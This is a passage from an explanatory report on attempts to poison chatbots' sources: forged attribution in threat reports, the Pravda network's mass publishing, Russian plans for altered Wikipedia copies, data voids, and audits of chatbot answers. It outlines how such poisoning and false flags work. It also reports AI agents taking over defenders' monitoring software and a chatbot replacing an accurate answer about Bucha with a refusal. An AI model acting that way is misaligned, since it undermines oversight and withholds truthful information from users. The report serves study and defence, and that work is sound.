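| Skewed sources | A few suppliers provide most of the reports | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| Conflicting reports | Sources disagree about what happened or who did it | 25.4% | 18.8% |

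These percentages don't measure how often a model blames the wrong group, because they cover all the tasks, including recommending software fixes, and one case can count under several weaknesses. Meng and colleagues also didn't plant any reports, so the failures come from ordinary, messy threat reports. However, an attacker who created a conflict between reports would be exploiting the most common of the four weaknesses.

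In one of their examples, a system linked a single incident to two different groups, TA577 and TA551, when sources disagreed about it. In another, a model blamed a group called Silence for the 2023 attacks on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, because early reports mentioned a tool associated with that group. Later evidence pointed only to a different group, Cl0p.

GPT-5 was the best model both at attributing attacks and at detecting false flags, which are clues planted to incriminate someone else. It linked attacks to the right group 89% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting false flags was only 0.68. The weakest model scored 0.29. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Detecting false flags seems harder than attributing attacks, although accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable.

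Meng and colleagues improved these scores with a consistency check. Their software changes details that shouldn't matter, such as the date or the victim's industry, and checks whether the model still names the same culprit. Combining the answers across these versions raised false-flag scores by 0.07 to 0.12. The check would probably not stop the model from blaming group B, because four pages containing firm accusations against B would still contain them after the date was changed.

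Getting a false report into such a system may not be difficult. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested the filters that decide whether a text concerns security. A specialized filter let through 97% of the irrelevant text they had made to imitate security alerts, and ChatGPT-4o, used as a filter, let through 75%. Criminals also announce data breaches that never happened, according to the paper, and the media and threat-intelligence feeds repeat these claims before anyone checks them. Confirmed cases of deliberate poisoning are rarely made public, so nobody outside the industry can say how common it is.

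### ARBITRA and altered threat reports

In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) deliberately altered threat reports. Their system, also called ARBITRA, reads a report and lists the attack techniques in it, using the standard names from MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. It doesn't name culprits, but attribution relies partly on techniques, so errors in the list could carry over into a judgment about who was responsible.

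ARBITRA uses three models that Jin and Shin trained for this task. Each reads the whole report and proposes a list of techniques. ARBITRA accepts any technique that all three propose. For each of the others, the models use the report to write arguments for and against it, and a scoring procedure weighs those arguments and decides.

Jin and Shin altered a set of test reports in three ways. They inserted plausible but unsupported claims about techniques, mixed in passages from unrelated reports, or reworded the phrases that would normally reveal a technique. The table gives precision (the share of listed techniques that were correct), followed by recall (the share of correct techniques that the system found).

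| Test reports | GPT-5.5 | ARBITRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% / 56% | 72% / 64% |
| Conflicting statements | 27% / 51% | 66% / 58% |
| Mixed reports | 28% / 50% | 66% / 55% |
| Reworded text | 32% / 51% | 70% / 55% |

ARBITRA did better in every condition, but it isn't clearly more resistant to the alterations. Jin and Shin report that it lost an average of 7% of its original precision, while GPT-5.5 lost 14%. These losses are relative to each system's starting precision, and GPT-5.5's was much lower. Mixing in unrelated reports lowered ARBITRA's precision by 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 5.7. Rewording lowered ARBITRA's recall by 9 points and GPT-5.5's by only 5. Arguing over each technique helps to reject false claims, but it can't recover a real technique that none of the three models noticed.

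### Olympic Destroyer

False attribution worked on people well before they began asking chatbots for answers. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It took down the Games' website, so visitors couldn't print their tickets, and cut off Wi-Fi for reporters. Press reports soon suggested culprits, and Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected some of those reports in its analysis. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, found that the malware shared small pieces of code with many unrelated groups and suspected that someone was trying to confuse investigators.

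The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a block of hidden data about the tools that built them. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus software. According to *The Olympic False Flag*, researchers at the security company Kaspersky at first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. After investigating on site in South Korea and checking the evidence manually, they found that the header didn't match the program it was in and concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied it.

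Kaspersky published this finding in March 2018 but still considered the true culprit an open question. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that the British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020. Jin and Shin attribute the malware to Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit. A chatbot that searched the web in the first weeks after the attack would have found the suspects but not the evidence of forgery.

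A false flag changes the evidence rather than the documents an AI system reads, so it isn't a directional bias attack by itself. But it can lead honest analysts to write misleading documents. Every report that the header matched Lazarus's was accurate, so a collection of such reports would have passed a fact-check while pointing to the wrong country. Rascagneres and Lee, two of the Talos researchers, warned that a guilty party can later cite other people's mistaken reports to deny an accusation.

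AI may make such forgeries easier to produce. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to imitate five known hacking groups, including Lazarus and Sandworm, on simulated networks. The agents won all ten tests on a company network, and 55% to 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the official profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues argue that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups. However, in eight of those tests the agents also took over the defenders' monitoring software, a technique that wasn't in any group's profile. An alert analyst might have noticed that supposedly different groups were using the same unusual technique.

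### Direct tests of false attribution

The evidence is much thinner on attribution than on opinion. Yang and colleagues planted documents on contested questions and measured how far the answers moved, as did Wu and Saxena. None of the threat-intelligence studies above planted reports blaming the wrong group for an attack and counted how often a chatbot repeated the accusation.

The closest experiments tested other kinds of claims. Metales and colleagues used simple statements about invented people, such as where someone was born. PoisonedRAG made a system name the wrong chief executive, but used documents written for one question known in advance. Li and colleagues asked who owns disputed territories and found that one country's state media moved answers toward that country's claim. This is the most direct of these tests because ownership is a form of attribution. These experiments support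 only an inference that copied sources could have a similar effect on answers about wartime responsibility, authorship, inventions and quotations.

That inference is stronger for obscure cases than for famous ones. Metales and colleagues also tested false versions of well-known facts. Without any reports, phi4 and the two Gemini models accepted them only 6% or 7% of the time. Three copies of a report raised that to between 16% and 31%, far below the rates for invented people. An attacker would therefore probably have more success reassigning credit for a little-known engineer's invention than for Edison's phonograph. Quotations may be even easier to misattribute, because websites copy them from one another and seldom give the original source.

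## Propaganda campaigns aimed at chatbots and what audits found

People who study real propaganda campaigns can show that a campaign exists much more easily than they can show that it changed an answer. The campaign they have studied most is the Pravda network, whose websites publish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. (The name means "truth" in Russian, and the network is separate from the old Soviet newspaper.)

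### How the Pravda network works

The network's first sites appeared in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 there were about 150, aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. About 40 are in Russian and carry the names of Ukrainian cities and regions. About 70 others target Europe in languages including Finnish and Irish, and some cover a single subject, such as NATO or Donald Trump. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in July 2025, Centrum.cz reports.

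The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes over 10,000 articles a day, or roughly 3.6 million a year. The sites copy and translate nearly all of this material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analyzed the German-language site and found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz. Some of the channels belong to state outlets such as RT, and others have names like "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy". The site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but had slowed to about 100 a day by June 2026.

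OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who had ChatGPT write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente", German for "lame duck". If this is the same channel as "Lame Duck", a chatbot may have written some of the text that the Pravda network then republished for other chatbots to find.

### Signs that the sites target machines

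Few people read the sites. NewsGuard reports that Pravda-en.com had about 955 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million monthly visits to RT's website. The Telegram channels connected with the network averaged 43 followers. The articles are also unpleasant to read, with awkward wording and errors in converting names from Cyrillic, as DW notes. Publishing this much for so few readers makes more sense if the intended audience is software. The American Sunlight Project's researchers coined the term "LLM grooming" for this, but they wrote only of "potential intent" in their *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, "Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots".

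DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research lab at the Atlantic Council, is more confident, calling the intent almost certain. It notes that the English-language site gives web crawlers a complete directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. But many ordinary publishers do the same so that search engines can find their pages. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data, held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

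Links on trusted websites may also help these campaigns. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) traced links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users add to posts. According to Riddle, Viginum documented the systematic insertion of such links into Wikipedia.

The most quoted evidence of intent is a boast by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia. In January 2025, he told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by publishing Russian narratives. Dougan is best known for his own fake local news sites, and his role in the Pravda network, if any, is unclear. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a hack of Dougan's systems had exposed his financial backers and the extent of his work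 for Russia.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor paid per article could build much the same network, with just as few readers, as one trying to reach chatbots.

### The Social Design Agency's plans

Much clearer evidence of intent comes from the Social Design Agency, a private Russian company that works for Vladimir Putin's presidential administration. The company is under US, British and EU sanctions and became known for Doppelgänger, a campaign that imitated the websites of Western newspapers. In 2026 someone leaked screenshots of its internal messages and plans. Bloomberg's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes "Project 2026", a plan for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and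 fake think tanks that would shape how people and chatbots understand politics.

The plan for Germany centers on a copy of the German Wikipedia. Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, which reports the German news site T-Online's reading of the leak, describes a planning document from January 2026. According to the document, the servers were already running and the copy had more than 200,000 pages. The agency hoped that ChatGPT and similar systems would draw on these pages when answering questions in German. The copy could follow the example of Ruviki, a Russian copy of Wikipedia that leaves out unwelcome material on the war in Ukraine and Alexei Navalny.

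T-Online reports a target of 500 hand-edited articles a month. At that rate the agency would need more than 33 years to edit every page, so for a long time nearly all of the site would be ordinary Wikipedia text. Anyone who checked a few random pages would probably find nothing wrong.

United24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network*, which summarizes Bloomberg's report, gives a lower target of 100 edited articles a month, along with the "training" of six AI platforms. An outsider can't train ChatGPT in the usual sense, so the word may mean publishing pages where AI companies will collect them, or it may have been used to impress a client.

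Some of what the planning documents describe is online. Bloomberg found three websites with altered Russian-language copies of Wikipedia articles about Armenia, which held a parliamentary election in June 2026. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* recounts that the agency had proposed adding invented criminal allegations against the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins University professor who studied an earlier leak from the agency, has little doubt that the screenshots are genuine. Genuine plans are good evidence of what the agency wanted, but not evidence that a chatbot used the pages. The figure of 200,000 comes from the agency itself.

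OpenAI has described a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an Israeli "expert community" and publishes a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. For example, a study of migration policy was attributed to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Most of the copied research would pass a fact-check, and it makes the index look respectable by association.

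OpenAI doesn't connect the institute with the Social Design Agency or say it was aimed at chatbots. The institute's posts reached few people, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

### Data voids

The retrieval attacks described earlier had to get the attacker's pages ranked above other people's. In a data void, there are few competing pages. If someone falsely claims that a village was captured, newspapers won't have already reported that it wasn't, and fact-checkers can't rebut the claim until someone has made it. So for a while, the only pages that closely match a question about the event are the ones published by whoever made it up.

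Suppose 10,000 web pages discuss whether NATO troops are fighting in Ukraine, and a propaganda network wrote 50 of them. A system that picked five of these pages at random would include at least one from the network about 2.5% of the time. Now suppose only 20 pages mention a supposed ring of 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, and the network wrote all 20. All five pages the system picked would come from the network, even though it wrote 20 pages instead of 50.

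In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked two models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. According to GDI, Russia had not, and only Russian state-aligned sites reported that it had. Mistral Large answered yes without a caveat. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's Defense Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

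The campaign hadn't changed either model, so the answer could change as soon as a reliable outlet wrote about Volnoye. It could also change at random from one attempt to the next. When GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, the answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that no evidence supported the claim.

### Seven audits side by side

Auditors usually test chatbots by asking about propaganda claims and classifying the answers. Their results differ enormously, largely because their questions do.

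For its March 2025 report, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots explained his reasons, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

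Alyukov and colleagues ran a smaller test the following month. They used 13 yes-or-no questions: five of NewsGuard's, three about widely debunked claims, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They put each question to four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

In *Talking points*, an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked chatbots in five languages about five broad topics, such as peace talks and refugees, and checked which sources they cited. NDR's journalists looked specifically for citations of the Pravda network.

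The largest audit is *GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos. Nilsson-Julien (2026) explains in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the audit used 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation is a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary Wagner Group. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was processing human bodies into meat.

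The same month, for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, wording each question both neutrally and as if the claim were true. GDI ran its test in October and deliberately used data voids.

| Audit | Questions | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, a third of the prompts designed to produce misinformation | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% rebutted it, 18.2% gave no verdict |
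| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, from broad to very obscure | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim, 8% linked to Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 5 broad topics, in neutral and slanted wording | 4 chatbots, 300 answers | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
| NDR, reported by Centrum.cz, 2026 | The journalists' own queries | 30 queries | 2 drew a citation of Pravda |
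| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims from three countries, neutral or leading | 6 chatbots, 30 questions each | About 75% rebutted the claim |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims by one fake foundation, in three languages | 5 models, 3,000 answers | 16.6% served the campaign, 30.9% didn't reveal the source's background, 52% rejected the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 models, 128 answers each | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

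The highest figures are less alarming than they seem because GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to Moscow and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. For Mistral, the figures were 20% and 48%. As a share of all 128 answers, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%. Those rates are still high, but GDI had chosen questions on which reliable sources were missing.

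NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. NPR also classified mixed answers as failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the claim, which came from a video impersonating it. The chatbot mentioned that it could find no official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

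Demos found that 30.9% of answers addressed the topic without revealing that the foundation is a sanctioned influence operation. Those answers didn't necessarily endorse the foundation, so the two smaller Demos percentages shouldn't be added to claim that nearly half of the answers spread propaganda. ISD's 18% includes citations of official Russian channels, and an answer about peace talks could reasonably quote the Russian foreign ministry.

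Citations of the Pravda network are easier to compare across audits. They appeared in 12% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and 8% of those that Alyukov and colleagues collected. ISD found only two links to the network in 300 answers. NDR found two in 30 queries, or 7%, but with so few queries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

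The ISD audit shows the effect of wording most clearly, because the chatbots and topics stayed the same. Chatbots cited a Russian state-attributed source in response to 11% of neutral questions, 18% of slanted questions, and 24% of requests for material to support a pro-Russian view, such as sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. The headline figure of 18% is an average across these groups, so it depends on the mix of questions the auditors asked.

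Obscure questions have an even stronger effect. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 of the 320 answers (11%) to their ten narrower questions and in none of the 96 answers to their three broad questions.

The chatbots also differed sharply. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda, and Grok did so six times. Microsoft's Copilot did so the other 28 times, in 35% of its 80 answers to the narrower questions. For obscure questions, the risk of getting a Pravda link was therefore much higher than the overall 8% for Copilot users and much lower for ChatGPT users.

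Some auditors test older or smaller models than most people use. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model in the Demos audit had since been retired and was only ever available to developers, not in ChatGPT. NPR tested the public versions of six popular chatbots. Its result looks much better than NewsGuard's from the year before, when chatbots rebutted only 48% of claims. Newer chatbots may well be more careful, but NPR also left out the requests designed to produce misinformation, and the published totals don't show how much of the improvement came from leaving them out.

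Unlike most of these audits, NPR's also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, counting a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to rebut the claim most of the time. Google and DuckDuckGo objected to the method, and Google said the questions were rare and not representative of normal use.

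Nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask chatbots the kinds of questions auditors test. Web traffic gives a rough idea that doesn't depend on which questions an auditor chooses. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian sites in the last quarter of 2025. Claude supplied almost 10% of one Pravda site's visits from links on other sites, but the site has so few readers that this represents very few people.

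### The dispute over grooming

NewsGuard concluded that the Pravda network had "infected" Western chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues disagree. They reason that if flooding the web had worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only where better sources were scarce. They blame these data voids and see more good journalism on neglected subjects as the remedy.

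They also found that only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. The rest presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to Pravda.

NewsGuard's own results are consistent with this. About 151 of the 450 chatbot answers it checked repeated a false claim, but only 56 of the 450 linked to a Pravda story, and some of those rebutted it. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without linking to the network. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which could explain some of these answers but not all.

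Links that appear only on obscure questions are consistent with flooding as well as with data voids, because flooding should have its greatest effect where other pages are scarce. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda republishes everything. But a network that copies 10,000 items a day will fill many voids without aiming at any. The researchers accept that a campaign could target such gaps, or even create them, and that their study is small.

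The absence of links to Pravda also doesn't show whether a model absorbed its claims in training, since a model that answers from memory has no source to cite. There is little evidence on whether models have absorbed them. When DFRLab gave the largest version of Llama 3.1 the opening of an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. In the same test, the model didn't reproduce text from Doppelgänger's news site, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages, so archiving a text doesn't guarantee that a model will memorize it. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. DFRLab warns that 250 documents may be enough to compromise a model, but that result involved a rare trigger phrase,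 not opinions about Ukraine.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "grooming". If it covers any mass publishing meant to reach chatbots, then a campaign that fills data voids is grooming chatbots, whether or not its organizers were targeting those particular voids. The more important disagreement is about the size of the effect. The skeptics have the better evidence for ordinary questions, but every audit that included obscure questions with a loaded premise found a real risk.

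### What would show that a campaign caused an answer

To show that a campaign caused an answer, an investigator has to find out what the chatbot would have said without the campaign. A citation to Pravda isn't enough, because Pravda republishes stories from state media, and the chatbot might have found the same claim at RT or the news agency TASS if Pravda had never existed.

GDI blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches, which is close to the right test. The sites almost disappeared from the results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claims barely changed (10 and 13 out of 34). The claims may have reached Claude through other sites. GDI warns that 34 answers are too few to show a difference.

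A convincing version of this test would repeat each question many times, with and without the campaign's pages, because the same model can give opposite answers to it. It would also include false claims that nobody had published. If a chatbot accepts those invented claims as often as the campaign's claims, its tendency to agree with the user explains the answers. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network had spread, so its results can't be used to tell whether the propaganda or this tendency was the cause.

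Distinctive mistakes can also help trace an answer to its source. If a network's machine translation garbles a name and a chatbot's answer contains the same error, the answer probably came from that network or a copy of it. It is much harder to test whether a model learned the campaign's claims in training, because that requires a second model trained without the campaign's text.

In a scathing blog post, *Haversack of RAG*, flyingpenguin argues that the Demos audit's researchers never established whether the models had retrieved the foundation's claims or learned them in training. Miller (2026) notes in *AI Manipulation* that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, which suggests that they retrieved at least some of it.

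The blog is more persuasive about intent. The Demos report treated a tag in the foundation's web pages as a strong sign that the foundation was targeting AI. The tag allows search engines to show excerpts of any length, and a common plugin for WordPress, a program for building websites, adds it automatically. The Euronews article that announced the Demos findings also has the tag, as does Bernhard's investigation of Dougan.

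Tracing a biased answer to its source doesn't always prove there was a campaign. Lautman describes a software engineer who found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all drew Crimea as part of Russia. He traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database widely used online, which lists the peninsula under Russian sovereignty. Lautman believes none of this was an accident, but the database entry doesn't show who was responsible for it or why.

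### Campaigns by other states

China's best-documented counterpart is Glassbridge, a group of public relations firms that spread Chinese state media under other names. Google identified it in 2024. Common Crawl, a major source of training data, has archived many of its sites, but DFRLab found no article text in the copies it checked. The sites use a routine design that loads articles with a script after the page opens. Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages, which seems to have kept the campaign out of that training data.

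The firms' press releases were ordinary pages, however, and some reached a model. Llama 3.1 could reproduce, almost word for word, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. The release came out as President Biden was attending a summit on democracy. This shows that the model memorized the text, but not that its answers about the war changed.

NPR's test also included Chinese and Iranian claims. When the testers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. A state can spread such claims for human readers, so their appearance in a chatbot's answer doesn't mean that the state was targeting chatbots. Riddle reports that Iran and North Korea use AI to write and translate propaganda, but that nobody has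 uncovered a large effort by either to contaminate the models.

Other governments may benefit without trying. The American think tank FDD (2026) lists Qatar and Turkey, along with Russia and China, as states whose freely available news has the same advantage in chatbots' citations as it does in training data.

A government with power over a chatbot's developer doesn't need to poison the chatbot's sources to tilt its answers. According to Centrum.cz, the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, seven questions about Russian propaganda claims. In Russian, Alice supported the Kremlin's version in six of its seven answers. In English, it refused to answer six of the seven questions. When he asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Alice generated an accurate answer, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it.

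### Companies and protesters

Businesses have a more obvious motive than most governments to manipulate chatbots, since a favorable answer can bring them customers. *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (beeweststudio, 2026) is a blog repost of a BBC investigation into companies that do this on a large scale. The BBC found biased answers about health and personal finance in ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. Google and other companies are trying to fix the problem.

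Many efforts to influence chatbots are legal and openly advertised. Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means writing and arranging web content so that chatbots are more likely to retrieve and cite it. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the business and cites a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. The companies' methods include publishing material for chatbots to find and editing existing content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

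A company that publishes accurate facts about its own printers is advertising, but another company could use the same skills to flood the web with complaints about a rival's printers. Miller is concerned that these companies are quickly developing methods that a state could adopt. He told Nilsson-Julien that his research doesn't accuse them of working for hostile states.

Some people poison chatbots as a protest. In 2026, members of a Reddit group posted fake stories that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and DuckDuckGo's AI search feature reported the deaths as fact, according to the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). Even a question about someone as heavily covered as Trump can fall into a data void, because news reports wouldn't normally mention that he hadn't died of rabies. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’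 AI systems*, says the group's posts imitate personal stories, which AI companies value as training data. The group had 46,000 followers by August, seven months after it started.

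## How many people see tilted answers and whether their views change

Audits count how often chatbots give tilted answers to the auditors' own questions. They don't show how many people receive such answers in ordinary use, or whether those people then change their views.

The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, published in 2026, estimates that chatbots in the European Union give at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. The project worked from public figures instead of chatbot records. In symbols, its total is

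$$R=\sum_{c}P_c\,u_c\,t_c\,m\,r$$

For each country *c*, *P* is the population, *u* is the share of people who use chatbots for news, and *t* is the share of news queries about Ukraine. The average number of prompts per visit is *m*, and *r* is the share of answers that show Russian influence.

| Factor | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits for news (*P* × *u*) | Population figures and the Reuters Institute's 2025 news survey | Counts one visit per user per month |
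| Share about Ukraine (*t*) | Google Trends | People may ask chatbots about different subjects than they search for |
| Prompts per visit (*m*) | A Nielsen Norman Group study | An average over all subjects, not just news |
| Russian-influenced share (*r*) | The ISD audit, about 18% | Two-thirds of the audit's questions were slanted |

In Germany, the project's figures imply that 4% of people use chatbots for news, which makes about 3.4 million visits a month in a country of 84 million. Its total for Germany is 126,710 Russian-influenced answers. If 18% of answers on Ukraine are Russian-influenced, that means about 704,000 answers on Ukraine, or one for every five visits. If people typed three prompts per visit, about 7% of visits would have to concern Ukraine. That share is possible during a war in Europe, but nobody has checked it against real conversations.

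### Errors in both directions

The count of visits is almost certainly too low. The Reuters Institute measures weekly use, and someone who asks a chatbot about the news every week makes at least four visits a month, not one. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) also reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, driven partly by Southern and Eastern Europe.

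The share about Ukraine could be wrong in either direction. Google Trends gives the most popular term a score of 100 and scores the others relative to it, without showing the number of searches. The project explains its method with an example in which "FIFA World Cup" scores 100 and "Trump" scores 50, so Trump counts as 50/150, or a third, of all searches. This works only if nobody searches for anything else. A third topic with a score of 50 would cut Trump's share to a quarter, so the result depends on which topics the researchers compare. They also left out searches for words such as "war" that mention neither Ukraine nor Russia, which lowers the estimate.

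The project's average number of prompts per visit may be based on very few people. Willison's *The 6 Types of Conversations with Generative AI* describes a Nielsen Norman study of chatbot use in which 18 people kept diaries for two weeks. If the average comes from that study or one of similar size, a few participants who sent many prompts per visit could change the total for the EU.

The last factor needs the most care because it decides what the total means. Maristany de las Casas counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources, not answers that took Russia's side. The total is proportional to this rate, so other rates are easy to try:

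| Rate used for the last factor | Answers per month |
|---|---|
| 36% (double) | 1,008,000 |
| 18% (the project's choice) | 504,000 |
| 11% (the audit's neutral questions only) | 308,000 |
| 9% (half) | 252,000 |
| 5% (answers that supported a false claim, in the test by Alyukov and colleagues) | 140,000 |

The audit's slanted questions raised the 18% rate. But the audit also gave its four chatbots equal weight. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and is far more popular than DeepSeek or Grok, so weighting the chatbots by use would raise the rate.

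The American Sunlight Project calls its figure a conservative baseline. This is probably right for answers that cite Russian sources, since four visits a month and the 11% rate would give about 1.2 million. But the number of tilted answers could be lower than the figure, and the number of misled people lower still. Half a million answers is about one a month for every 900 residents of the EU, and one person could receive several of them in an evening.

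### Students who read poisoned answers

*Topic-FlipRAG*, which describes an attack that edits documents to tilt answers across a whole topic, includes a small experiment on readers. The researchers divided 54 college students into two groups of 27 and gave both a simple question-answering service. One group's service used clean documents. The other group's included documents that the researchers had poisoned to favor vegetarianism or oppose colonizing space. The students didn't know the purpose of the study. Each used the service for three rounds per topic, then rated their position on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favor).

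| Question | Attacker's side | Clean group | Poisoned group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should people become vegetarian? | For | 0.45 | 0.61 | +0.16 |
| Should humans colonize space? | Against | 0.76 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

The paper describes these results as shifts of more than 16%. The percentages are shares of the scale's full range, so each shift is about one step on a seven-point scale. They don't mean that 16% of the students changed their minds.

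The students gave their ratings only after using the service, so the researchers could compare the groups but couldn't tell whether any particular student's view had changed. With 27 people per group, the groups may also have differed from the start. If individual ratings typically varied by 0.3 around the average, which is plausible for a divisive question, the margin of error on each difference would be about 0.16, as large as the difference.

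The two differences point in opposite directions, each toward the attacker's side, so a more agreeable poisoned group couldn't explain both. The result is a reasonable sign that poisoned documents can affect readers, but a poor guide to the size of the effect. The participants were also students who rated their views right after reading answers from a service the researchers controlled.

### Larger experiments with slanted assistants

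Other experimenters have told a model which side to favor instead of poisoning its sources. Their studies include many more people but test only the final step, whether a tilted answer changes a reader's opinion.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to one-sided poisoning. The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a given topic had the same mix of four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary also appeared in the search results above or below it.

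People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favorably on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points less favorably. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Only the summaries of harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

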